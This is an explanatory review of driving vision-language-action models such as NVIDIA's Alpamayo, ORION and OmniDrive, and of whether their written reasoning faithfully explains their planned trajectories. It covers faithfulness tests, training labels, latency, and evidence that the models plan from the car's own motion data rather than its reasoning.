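# Driving models that explain themselves: whether the explanations are faithful, how they hold up under domain shift and attack, and what a safety case needs

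## What it means for a driving model to explain itself

Some neural networks that researchers build for self-driving cars use the same camera images to produce both a path for the car over the next few seconds and a sentence in ordinary language that gives a reason for that path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) opens with a typical example, "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". In the path that accompanies this sentence, the car slows as it nears the crossing.

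A passenger or crash investigator who reads that sentence as an explanation relies on what Manalu and colleagues call a double promise. The first is that the stated reason influenced the manoeuvre, so that a different reason would have led to a different path. The second is that the pedestrian is really there and is a cause of the slowing. Producing the sentence and the path together doesn't guarantee either promise. Good test scores don't guarantee them either, because the usual tests compare the text with reference answers and the path with a recorded drive, and a model can do well on both while something other than the stated reason determines where the car goes. Developers nonetheless offer the text as an explanation. NVIDIA, which publishes the Alpamayo family of driving models, advertises written reasons that "explain why a vehicle makes specific decisions".

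### Inputs, outputs and scores

Networks of this kind are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A driving VLA takes camera images and text and outputs both language and a driving action. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, write the general structure as

$$a = H(F(x))$$

Here x is everything the model receives, F is a large network that processes images and text together, and H is a smaller component that turns F's internal representation into an action a. The input x usually includes several camera views, sometimes laser measurements of distance, and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". It also includes the ego state, which is the car's own speed, acceleration and recent path. A car moving at 10 metres per second will travel about 10 metres in the next second, almost regardless of what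 the cameras show. A model can therefore use the ego state to produce a reasonable path while making little use of the images.

The reasoning trace is the text the model generates about the scene and its decision. Papers also call it a chain of thought or a chain of causation, and it ranges from one sentence to a long series of questions and answers. The trajectory is the planned path, written as a list of positions the car should reach at fixed times. Some models output steering and braking commands instead, but most of the evidence on explanations concerns trajectories.

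Researchers compare trajectories by distance. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the points that two trajectories assign to the same moment:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert a_t - a^{*}_t\rVert$$

The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the end points of the model's trajectory and the human driver's. Suppose the driver slowed for a pedestrian and was 5, 8 and 9 metres along the road after one, two and three seconds, while the model's trajectory runs through 5, 9 and 14 metres. The gaps are 0, 1 and 5 metres, so the average displacement error (ADE) is (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2 metres and the FDE is 5 metres. Neither score depends on the direction of the error. If the model's end point were 13 metres along the road and 3 metres to the left, it would still be 5 metres from the driver's, and both scores would be the same even though the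 car would swerve instead of driving straight on.

Manalu and colleagues use ADE and FDE differently, to compare two trajectories from the same model before and after a change to its images or text. A large value means that the change affected the path substantially, but it doesn't show whether the driving got better or worse.

Open-loop testing compares a model's prediction with a recorded drive, which cannot react to what the model does. In NVIDIA's example, a car changes lanes, but the vehicle beside it in the replay continues on its recorded course. Closed-loop testing lets the model drive in a simulator, which carries out each action and renders the resulting view, so errors affect what happens next and can compound. The two kinds of test can give sharply conflicting results. Hu and colleagues list results on Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark, for two planners that use no language.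 UniAD has a smaller open-loop error than ThinkTwice (0.73 metres against 0.95) but a much lower closed-loop driving score (about 46 against 62).

### Faithful and plausible explanations

None of these scores measures whether the sentence gives the model's actual reasons for choosing the path. To address that question, the field borrows a distinction from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A program trained on human-written explanations to explain decisions after the fact will tend towards plausibility, because nothing in its training ties the text to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives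 a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasons.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings measure plausibility instead. An explanation can also help people at a task without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the system and would do better with it, but the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the model works. They also want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation leaves something out, so it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is,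 for which model and on which inputs.

A plausible explanation of a car's behaviour can easily be wrong, as tests by the robotaxi company Motional and researchers from MIT show. The team had built CW-Net, a system that explains a car's behaviour in concepts that people easily understand (Zewe, 2026, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*). In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, which looked like the cause. According to Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, the researchers took the cone away and the car stopped in the same place again. CW-Net had been registering a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. In another test, the car stopped every time it came near a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that it had recognised the cyclist. Infobae's *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento* (2026) reports that the planner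 had in fact chosen a path that would have ended in a collision, and emergency braking had stopped the car. People came up with these mistaken explanations, and a model that learned to write about driving from people's descriptions could well give the same ones.

Removing the cone is an intervention, meaning that the experimenter changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the output changes. The test was worth running because it could have contradicted the obvious explanation, and it did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a general requirement that any check on an explanation be able to refute it.

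### Reasoning that helps, reasoning that fits

Papers on driving do not always distinguish faithfulness from the other merits a written reason can have. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, use the term functional reasoning for reasoning that improves the driving, whether or not it reports how the model reached its decision. Grounding means that the trace matches what is in the scene. Reasoning-action consistency means that the trajectory the model outputs matches the manoeuvre stated in the text. The invented cases below illustrate the differences between these properties.

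| Reasoning trace | Scene | What the car does, and why | Holds | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian entering the crosswalk, slow down" | A pedestrian is there | Keeps its speed, because the ego state alone fixes the path | Grounding | Consistency, faithfulness, function |
| The same | The crosswalk is empty | Slows, because the ego state shows a car already braking | Consistency | Grounding, faithfulness, function |
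| "Nudge left around the parked van" | There is no van | Goes straight on, and drives better than it would with no text, whatever the text says | Function | Grounding, consistency, faithfulness |
| "Pedestrian entering the crosswalk, slow down" | A shadow that the model misreads as a pedestrian | Slows needlessly, because of the misreading | Faithfulness, consistency | Grounding, function |

All four traces would sound reasonable to somebody who saw only the text. Conversely, a faithful explanation can sound odd. If a network steers by the bushes at the roadside, for example, a faithful explanation has to mention the bushes. Faithfulness and consistency are the only pair of properties that are not fully independent, since a text that names the wrong manoeuvre cannot be a faithful account of it.

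Consistency is much the easier of the two to achieve. Foutter and colleagues write o for the observation (images and ego state), z for the trace and a for the trajectory, and describe a model that reasons before it acts as

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\,\pi(z \mid o)$$

The trace depends on the observation, and the trajectory depends on both the trace and the observation. The observation can therefore affect the trajectory directly, without going through the text. A model can brake because of a pedestrian in the image and separately generate a sentence about the pedestrian that fits the braking. The sentence would be grounded in the image and consistent with the braking, even though it had no effect on the braking.

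Foutter and colleagues define a strict, "mechanistic" form of faithfulness in which observations can affect the trajectory only through the reasoning trace. If somebody overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the trace of such a model, the car has to turn right, whatever the images show. They show that a model of this kind would pass every error-free check of grounding and consistency, so a failed check is evidence against mechanistic faithfulness. However, a model can pass all of these checks without being faithful in this sense.

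Their standard also rules out the trace in the table that misreads a shadow, because it requires a trace to match the scene. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, that trace would count as a faithful report of a mistake. This sense is more useful to crash investigators, who need a true account of the model's error.

Changing the scene can also test whether a model's explanation gives the real reason for its action. In an example from Foutter and colleagues, a fallen tree blocks the lane. The trace notes that the adjacent lane is clear and the centre line is dashed, and the trajectory changes lanes. If the tree is the real reason for the lane change, the car should go straight on when the tree is edited out of the image.

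### From saliency maps to written reasons

Early explanations of driving networks were saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's output. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, made such maps for PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that turned the view from a front camera into a steering angle. The maps picked out lane markings, parked cars and bushes along the road. In a test on 200 images, shifting only the highlighted regions sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background changed it far less. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, added a filter that kept only the regions that affected steering. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks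 for Saliency Maps*, showed why such tests are needed. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones and computed the maps again. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps as before, and their output resembled that of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of these results may be artefacts of the tasks that Adebayo and colleagues chose. This weakens the case against particular methods, but a map's looking right is still not a reason to trust it.

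In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues attached a caption generator to a driving network and trained it on 5,588 dashcam videos, keeping another 1,396 for validation and testing. Paid annotators, who had not driven the cars, imagined themselves as driving instructors and wrote down what each driver did and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are rationalisations and that no human can record what a network was "thinking". They tried to tie the captions to the controller by directing both to the same regions of the image. Human judges accepted 66 per cent of the explanations from the best tied version and 64 per cent from the untied one, a difference of five clips in 250, but these judgements measured only plausibility. Researchers then began using language models for planning as well as commentary. Hu and colleagues trace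 the line from GPT-Driver and DriveGPT4 to systems such as AutoVLA, and *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) pairs a written chain of causation with a trajectory planner. Unlike a caption added afterwards, a reason written before the plan can in principle shape it. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, still rated self-explaining driving models as not faithful, along with saliency maps. He gave a higher rating to counterfactual explanations, which show a small, meaningful change to the image that would reverse the model's decision. In one experiment he reports, 13 of the 20 people who saw counterfactual explanations discovered a hidden flaw in a driving classifier, while nobody in a control group of 20 did.

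### Three uses of the word "adversarial"

Research on whether these models work outside the laboratory uses "adversarial" for things that have little in common. Adversarial domain transfer is a training method and involves no attack on the car. It addresses domain shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use, such as the differences in texture, light and traffic between a simulated street and a real one. Developers add a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell from the driving model's internal features whether an image came from the simulator or a real road. They train the driving model to produce features that make the discriminator fail. Once the discriminator can only guess, the features no longer contain the difference it was relying on, and developers hope that skills learned in simulation will transfer to real roads.

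An adversarial attack is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail, for example with faint noise in a camera image or a printed patch beside the road. Adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations both depend on finding a small change to the input that alters the output. The explanation needs a change that means something to a person, such as an extra car in the left lane, while an attacker is usually better off with one that people overlook.

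Attack transfer occurs when an alteration devised to fool one model also fools another. This is a security problem because an attacker can practise on a model that anyone can download, then try the result on a car whose software is secret. Attack transfer differs from domain transfer, in which a model applies a skill learned in one environment in another.

Developers who want to put a self-explaining driving model on the road must address domain shift and attacks in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. NVIDIA already uses reasoning traces in its safety validation work to examine how the model interprets the scene, and the traces' value for this purpose depends on how faithful they are.

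## How the text and the trajectory are produced

A reasoning trace can affect the trajectory only if the model has a connection that carries information from the text to the trajectory. Only some driving VLAs have such a connection, and in those, other information also reaches the trajectory. To compare the designs, suppose a car is approaching a crosswalk at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The model has to produce a sentence and a trajectory for the next few seconds.

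*Devil is in Narrow Policy* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) sorts driving VLAs into two groups. In one, the language model itself outputs the path as tokens, the small units in which it also generates text. In the other, a separate planner turns the language model's internal state into a path.

### AutoVLA: one sequence for words and movements

AutoVLA belongs to the first group. Its developers added a codebook of action tokens, which stand for movements of the car, to Qwen2.5-VL, an existing model for images and text. At the crosswalk, AutoVLA generates a structured chain of thought that includes a reason for slowing down, then continues the same sequence with action tokens that make up the braking path.

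A language model computes each token from all the tokens before it, so, as Manalu and colleagues point out, changing AutoVLA's text directly changes the input from which it computes the path. But that input also includes the images, the ego state and the driving instruction, and the design doesn't fix how much weight each gets. On some steps there may be no reasoning text, because AutoVLA can switch between reasoning first and acting straight away.

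Chen and colleagues note that when a model generates a path as tokens, the usual training objective doesn't reward near misses. If the right value is 31.5, an answer of 31.4 need not score any better than 21.4. In *ORION*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the cameras, the vision encoder and the language model the same and changed only how the model produced its path. On Bench2Drive, the version that wrote its path as plain text had a driving score of 42, and the version with a separate generative planner scored 78. Gains of this size give developers a strong reason to add a planner, even though it puts another network between the words and the path.

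### Alpamayo: a decoder that attends to the stored text

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models combine a language backbone with a separate path decoder, the action expert. According to the model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the first public version takes four frames from each of four cameras and the car's last 16 recorded positions. The backbone processes these and generates a short causal explanation, such as "yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". For every token, whether it comes from an image or a word, the backbone stores two sets of numbers in each layer, called keys and values, which later computations use to look up earlier results. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) writes this store as

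$$h(x, y) = \{(K_\ell, V_\ell)\}_{\ell=0}^{L-1}$$

where x is the input, y is the generated sentence and L is the number of layers.

The action expert starts from random noise. Over five or ten small steps, it turns the noise into 64 pairs of values, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second. At each step it attends to the stored keys and values and computes a correction v:

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, o, z)$$

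Here o is the observation, z is the sentence, δ is the step size, and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished plan). In training, NVIDIA mixes a human driver's recorded controls with noise and has the action expert predict the controls minus the noise. Suppose the driver braked at −2 metres per second squared and the noise value was 0.6. At t = 0.5, the mixture is −0.7, and the correct prediction is −2.6. Moving at that rate for the remaining half takes the value from −0.7 to −2. Because the process starts from noise, the same images and sentence can lead to different paths.

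The sentence can influence the path because the action expert has access to its keys and values. But the action expert also has access to those of the images and the ego state, so it can get the pedestrian's position and the car's speed without using the words. Even heavy use of the text's keys and values would not prove that the words matter. The backbone computed these keys and values while attending to the images, so they can contain visual information that the sentence leaves out.

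The training procedure in *Alpamayo-R1* further weakens the link between the text and the trajectory. In supervised training, errors in the action expert's path update the action expert but not the backbone, which writes the text, because NVIDIA blocks the training signal between them. The backbone separately learns to continue its text with a path of its own, written in 128 tokens, but the car does not follow that path. Generating it took 222 milliseconds in NVIDIA's test, compared with about 9 milliseconds for the action expert.

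### ORION: everything through one token

ORION's language model answers a series of questions before it plans. At the crosswalk it would describe the scene, review what happened in earlier frames, analyse the situation and recommend an action. A final question then ends in a special planning token, and the planner receives only the internal state s that the language model computes for this token. In symbols,

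$$s \sim p(s \mid x_s, x_h, x_q, x_a), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid s)$$

where the inputs to s are the current scene, the history, the user's instruction and the generated answers, in that order.

This resembles the mechanistic faithfulness that Foutter and colleagues define, since everything that affects the path does so through s. But s is a list of numbers that nobody can interpret, and the language model computes it from both the scene and the answers. The pedestrian can therefore affect s, and through it the braking, even if no answer mentions a pedestrian.

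Fu and colleagues present examples in which ORION's path fits its stated decision, and they describe the path as following the reasoning. The design allows for that, but it equally allows the scene to determine both the answers and the path. They also found that adding questions and answers to the planning training raised the driving score from 74 to 78. The additional training therefore helps, but this result does not show that the answers ORION generates on a given drive affect where the car goes.

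### OmniDrive: a justification that comes too late

In *OmniDrive* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the language model writes the path as text and then justifies it. A typical training answer lists coordinates, then explains that this trajectory keeps the car in its lane and avoids obstacles. Since a language model computes each token from the ones before it, the explanation cannot have affected the coordinates. Manalu and colleagues instead describe OmniDrive as having a planning head that isn't conditioned on the generated text. The two descriptions differ on which component outputs the path, but in both of them the justification cannot affect it.

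In the version that writes coordinates first, the path can affect the justification, so the two may well agree. OmniDrive could therefore score well on reasoning-action consistency even though its explanations come after the fact. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that OmniDrive gave about 24 per cent of its attention during planning to input text, much more than it gave to the images. Attention weights are only indirect evidence of what determines an output, but the finding suggests that input text can strongly affect OmniDrive's planning even though the explanations it writes afterwards do not.

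Putting the text first and giving it more influence can let language override what the cameras show. *GridDriver* (2026) warns of this risk in its design for onboard use, where changing the text before the plan did change the path. If such a model wrote that the crosswalk was clear, it might drive on despite a visible pedestrian.

### Where the training explanations come from

A model learns to write explanations from examples written by people or other models. NVIDIA calls its examples Chain of Causation labels. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a set of 700,000 short video segments, most of which other AI models labelled. NVIDIA says it needs people to verify roughly a tenth of the labels. The paper lists further training on human-written labels as future work.

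Human labelling of a clip starts from the moment about half a second before the driver changes what the car is doing. Annotators watch the two seconds before that moment and list whatever might matter, such as a pedestrian near the crosswalk. They then watch the six seconds after it, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list ("yield", for instance) and write a sentence linking that decision to items they listed. In automatic labelling, a model such as GPT-5 follows similar instructions and receives the video along with the driver's path, speed and sequence of manoeuvres.

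The order of these steps avoids a serious flaw in older datasets, whose explanations sometimes cited events that had not yet happened. NVIDIA also excludes vague advice, such as to be cautious, and background details, such as sunny weather. A second annotator checks each human label, and experienced auditors recheck 10 to 20 per cent. To evaluate the labels, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its answers agreed with those of human evaluators 92 per cent of the time. In GPT-5's evaluation, the structured labels scored 132.8 per cent higher on cause and effect than free-form ones.

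But all these checks test whether the stated cause fits the scene and the driver's action, not whether it was the driver's actual reason. Somebody who slowed before the crosswalk may have noticed the pedestrian, been looking for a parking space, or slowed out of habit. The annotator knows that the car slowed and looks for something visible that would justify it, so the label is a rationalisation of the driver's behaviour even when it is correct. The label also depends partly on NVIDIA's rules, under which annotators should prefer the immediate cause. When a car stops third in line at a red light, for example, the label gives the stopped car in front as the reason, not the light.

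From these labels, the backbone learns what an annotator would write about a human driver in a similar scene. The action expert learns which path the driver took, given the scene and the annotator's sentence. Training encourages it to use the text to some extent, because the annotator had seen the next six seconds and a sentence like "yield to the pedestrian" strongly hints at what happened. On the road, the model generates the sentence only from the same images and ego state that the action expert already has, so the sentence adds no new information about the street. Generating it may still help the model work out what to do.

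No label in this process describes the model's own computation. A model could therefore mention a pedestrian at an empty crosswalk because it has learned what people often write when a driver slows there. NVIDIA's later reinforcement learning adds a reward for agreement between sentence and path, but it wouldn't penalize this error, since a sentence about a pedestrian agrees with braking.

Other developers' labels are further removed from any driver's reasons. For OmniDrive, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the expert's trajectory and had it explain why that trajectory was safe. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2-VL, another vision-language model, write ORION's questions and answers. Chen and colleagues used a planner to generate additional safe trajectories for recorded scenes, then had a language model write reasoning for the whole enlarged set, so some of the explanations give reasons for manoeuvres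 that no driver made.

Outsiders can inspect only a small part of NVIDIA's data. *LLM Info* (2026), NVIDIA's overview of the Alpamayo family, lists 2,077 human-verified labels in the public dataset and 3 million private reasoning traces for Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. However, the model card for Alpamayo 1 lists 700,000 traces, as does *Alpamayo-R1*. The higher figure may include data that NVIDIA added later, but the company's documents do not explain the difference.

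### The Alpamayo versions

"Alpamayo" now refers to several models of very different sizes. NVIDIA released the first as Alpamayo-R1 and renamed it Alpamayo 1 in January 2026, so papers use both names for the same weights.

| Model | Weights released | Size | Reinforcement learning | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 (formerly R1) | December 2025 | 10.5 billion parameters | No | Research, and as a teacher for smaller models |
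| Alpamayo 1.5 | March 2026 | About 10 billion | Yes | Research and development, and as a teacher |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | August 2026 | 34 billion | Yes | Offline teacher, evaluator and labeller |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | November 2026 | 2-billion-parameter backbone plus action expert | Yes | Onboard a vehicle |

The released 10-billion-parameter R1 model received only supervised training, as NVIDIA states in the notes that accompany the code, *Alpamayo 1*. Manalu and colleagues describe it the same way. Other papers that test the R1 weights disagree on whether NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The confusion is understandable, because *Alpamayo-R1* reports reinforcement learning at length and NVIDIA's overview presents it as the third stage of training without limiting this to particular versions.

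*Alpamayo-R1* measured the effect of reinforcement learning on a model with only half a billion parameters, whose score for reasoning-action consistency rose from 0.62 to 0.85. The public R1 model is about twenty times larger and never had this training, so the improvement cannot be assumed to apply to it. For the same reason, a poor match between the public model's reasoning and its trajectory is not evidence that NVIDIA's consistency reward failed.

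Alpamayo 1.5 did undergo reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026). Manalu and colleagues treat the two versions as a comparison of training methods because, they say, the versions differ only in this last stage of training. But NVIDIA's documents also list a newer backbone, Cosmos-Reason2, and the ability to follow navigation instructions and answer questions as changes in version 1.5. If the two models respond differently to an edited sentence, reinforcement learning is therefore only one possible explanation.

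### What it costs to write a reason

Generating reasoning delays each new plan, and the car keeps moving in the meantime. *Alpamayo-R1* reports the time for one planning step on an NVIDIA RTX 6000 Pro graphics card. Processing the images and other inputs took about 20 milliseconds, generating 40 tokens of reasoning took 70, and producing the path took 9, for a total of 99. Without the reasoning, the total was 29 milliseconds. At 10 metres per second, the car approaching the crosswalk would travel about 1 metre before it had a new plan if the model generated reasoning, and about 30 centimetres if it didn't.

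The 99-millisecond latency that NVIDIA often cites does not apply to the model that people can download. z-lab's *Alpamayo R1 10B*, a page for an optimised version of the public weights, gives an average of 704 milliseconds on an RTX PRO 6000 before optimisation, in which time the car would cover 7 metres. z-lab's optimisations cut this to 155 milliseconds. NVIDIA's breakdown does not give the size of the model it timed, and a smaller model could account for much of the gap.

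NVIDIA designed Alpamayo 2 Edge to reason on a car's own computer. *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a trajectory on DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for vehicles. To save time, the model generates reasoning only when needed, which makes sense for driving but leaves gaps in the record. If the model treats the approach to a crosswalk as routine and the car hits a pedestrian, investigators may find no reasoning trace for the moments before the collision.

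Another way to save time is to run planning more often than reasoning. *AutoMoT* (2026) describes a model that runs reasoning and action at different rates. The path can then respond quickly to a pedestrian while the latest text still describes the street as it was before the pedestrian stepped out. That text might accurately explain an earlier plan but not the current one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that ORION needs too much computation for real-time driving.

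### From the laboratory to production cars

The strongest public evidence that an Alpamayo model has driven a real car comes from *Alpamayo-R1*, in which NVIDIA reports that the model handled complex urban situations in a test vehicle without human intervention. NVIDIA gives no mileage, so the report could describe a handful of successful drives or thousands. According to the notes published with the Alpamayo 1 code, the released model is not a complete driving system, lacks the necessary backup safety mechanisms and has not gone through automotive-grade validation.

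In its August 2026 overview, NVIDIA described the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in the cloud and not in vehicles. Developers can train a smaller model on a large model's outputs, a process called distillation, and install the smaller one in a car. The large model's reasoning trace is at best an account of its own decision. The small model may have learned to produce similar paths in a different way, and it may not write any text. If a developer later asks Alpamayo 2 Super why the small model braked, the answer will be one network's rationalisation of another's behaviour, much like an annotator's sentence about a human driver.

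NVIDIA's position changed with Alpamayo 2 Edge, which it designed to run onboard. So far, the evidence for the model comes from NVIDIA's own figures for speed and simulated driving. The company also cites more than 600,000 downloads of the Alpamayo models and a licence that allows commercial use of the newer ones, but neither shows that a production car relies on an Alpamayo model in traffic.

NVIDIA's summaries also need checking against its research. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the car left the road 35 per cent less often in simulation, but NVIDIA's overview reports this figure as a reduction in close encounters with other road users. The measured rate of close encounters fell from 4 per cent of scenarios to 3 per cent, but each figure has a stated uncertainty of 2 to 3 percentage points, so the test does not establish a real reduction.

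## Whether planning needs the reasoning at all

Developers accept the delay that reasoning adds because they expect a model that reasons first to drive better. To test this, Xurui Song and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University trained the same model with and without written reasoning (*More Than Meets the Eye?*, first posted in October 2025). Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference to the driving scores.

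### The DriveMind experiment

Song and colleagues built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, Motional's collection of real drives. In each sample, the model receives pictures taken at the same moment by eight cameras, along with text giving the car's current velocity, its positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and a point further along the route. The model has to write its reasoning and then list where the car should be at each fifth of a second over the next three seconds.

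GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for the training samples. It received the images, the recorded positions of nearby objects, the state of the traffic lights and the path the human driver went on to take. It was instructed to explain that path as if predicting it, without mentioning the future data. Human reviewers checked 5,000 samples and rejected only two. The text therefore fits the scene and the path well, but like NVIDIA's labels it is an after-the-fact rationalisation of what the driver did.

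The team then trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, on several versions of the dataset, each with something left out. They tested each resulting model on 200 examples of each of 14 scenario types. The table gives results for the three-second horizon. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100. Other road users in the simulation follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

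| Images | Reasoning | Text about motion and route | Closed-loop score | ADE (metres) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All | 92.38 | 0.33 | 2.15% |
| Yes | No | All | 92.60 | 0.33 | 2.55% |
| No | No | All | 92.54 | 0.32 | 2.45% |
| Yes | Yes | No recent path | 87.93 | 0.78 | 5.09% |
| Yes | Yes | Route only | 81.32 | 2.04 | 5.27% |
| Yes | Yes | None | 79.19 | 2.26 | 6.58% |

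The top three scores lie within a quarter of a point of each other. The model with reasoning had slightly fewer collisions, but the difference is about 11 scenarios in 2,800 and could easily be chance. Taking away the text about motion and route lowered the score by 13 points. A second vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6, also did no better with images and reasoning, scoring 91.32 with both and 92.87 with neither.

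Song and colleagues base their reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis on this. They propose that these models plan mainly from the text about the car's own motion, and that the written reasoning is "an ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator", meaning that the models don't use it to turn the inputs into a path.

### How a model can drive without looking

The hypothesis rests on shortcut learning, in which a model reduces its training error by using a cue that usually predicts the right answer, without acquiring the skill its developers wanted. In driving, the car's recent motion is such a cue, because a car that has been braking for the past second will probably keep braking for the next one. If the driver was braking for a pedestrian, the recorded speeds already reflect that reaction, and a model that extends them will brake without detecting the pedestrian. In the test scenarios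 where a car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the model without images scored 95.06, against 95.27 for the model with images and reasoning. The shortcut fails when a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a car travelling at a steady speed, because the need to brake can't be predicted from the car's recent motion.

The drop from 92 to 79 is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks, because the text about motion contains information that any planner needs. Pictures from a single moment don't show the car's speed, and without it no planner could predict where the car will be in three seconds. Song and colleagues also found that removing the text lowered scores by 17 points in hard scenarios and by fewer than 7 in simple ones, and concluded that models depend on shortcuts more when driving gets harder. But the simple scenarios include cars standing in traffic, whose future positions are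 easy to guess without knowing their speed.

The score of the model without images is better evidence, although it also raises doubts about the test. The closed-loop score multiplies a gate g by a weighted average of five marks:

$$S = 100\,g \cdot \frac{5(d + t + r) + 4\ell + 2k}{21}$$

The gate is zero if the car causes a serious collision, leaves the drivable area or makes hardly any progress. The marks are for driving on the correct side (d), time to collision (t), progress along the driver's route (r), keeping to the speed limit (ℓ) and comfort (k). No term penalises running a red light, so a model that cannot detect the light loses points for running it only if the car hits or nearly hits something, which may not happen within three seconds.

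Song and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They tested the model trained with images and reasoning on pictures of a contradictory scene, and its score stayed at 92.27. They write that such results reflect the weakness of the evaluation, not safe planning. Because only the pictures changed, the test does show that a model that had received images throughout its training planned almost as well with pictures of the wrong street. The equal scores with and without reasoning are weaker evidence about the model, because even excellent reasoning has little room to raise the score on a test that rewards extending the car's motion.

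Song and colleagues did not train a model with images but without reasoning or the text about motion and route. Comparing such a model with the one in the last row of the table would have shown whether reasoning helps once the shortcut is unavailable.

### What the attention weights add

The study also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes a new one. For a given layer, the share that goes to a passage S, such as the reasoning, is

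$$G_S = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} \bar{a}_j}{\sum_{j} \bar{a}_j}$$

where $\bar{a}_j$ is the total attention that the tokens of the path give to the earlier token j, averaged over the layer's parallel attention components. Song and colleagues calculated this for a version of the model that they had trained further with reinforcement learning. In its final layer, the path gave 27 per cent of its attention to the text about motion and route, 19 per cent to the model's own reasoning and less than 2 per cent to the images. While the model was writing the reasoning, the images received nearly 12 per cent.

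Song and colleagues' figures don't support their strong conclusion that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected. The reasoning received about ten times as much attention as the images, and two-thirds as much as the text that is said to determine the plan. The measure also adds up attention over all the tokens in a passage, so long passages tend to get larger shares. As with OmniDrive, attention weights are only indirect evidence of what determines the path. The low figure for images agrees with the result of the test that used wrong images, which is better evidence because it measured the effect of changing the input.

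### Giving the model false motion data

To detect shortcuts without training new models, the team altered the text about the car's motion and measured how far the path moved. In the first probe, they added a small sideways velocity, equal to a fraction δ of the car's speed. If $p_i$ is the end point of the original path in scenario i and $\tilde{p}_i$ the end point after the change, the mean final deviation over n scenarios is

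$$\mathrm{MFD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert p_i - \tilde{p}_i\rVert$$

The relative intervention degree divides each deviation by the distance that the false velocity alone would carry the car:

$$\mathrm{RID} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert p_i - \tilde{p}_i\rVert}{\delta\, v_i\, T}$$

Here $v_i$ is the car's speed and T is the length of the plan, three seconds. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, a 10 per cent offset is a leftward drift of 1 metre per second, which would carry it 3 metres left by the end of the plan. If the end point moves by 3 metres, the RID is 1. A model that steers back towards its lane would score below 1.

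In 300 scenarios, a 2 per cent offset moved the reinforcement-trained model's end point by an average of 0.55 metres, with an RID of 1.00. A 10 per cent offset moved it by an average of 5.89 metres, with an RID of 2.17. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, also followed the false data at 10 per cent, with a deviation of 2.55 metres and an RID of 1.35.

Song and colleagues argue that a model planning from the scene should largely ignore the offset, because the images show where the car is. However, still images cannot show whether a car is drifting, so a planner has good reason to trust the velocity it receives. An uncorrected drift would produce an RID of about 1. It does not explain the RID of 2.17, which means the model's path ended more than twice as far off course as the drift would have taken it. One possible explanation is that sideways velocity in recorded drives often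 marks the start of a turn, and the model continued the turn. That would be a shortcut, but the probe cannot distinguish it from other kinds of overreaction.

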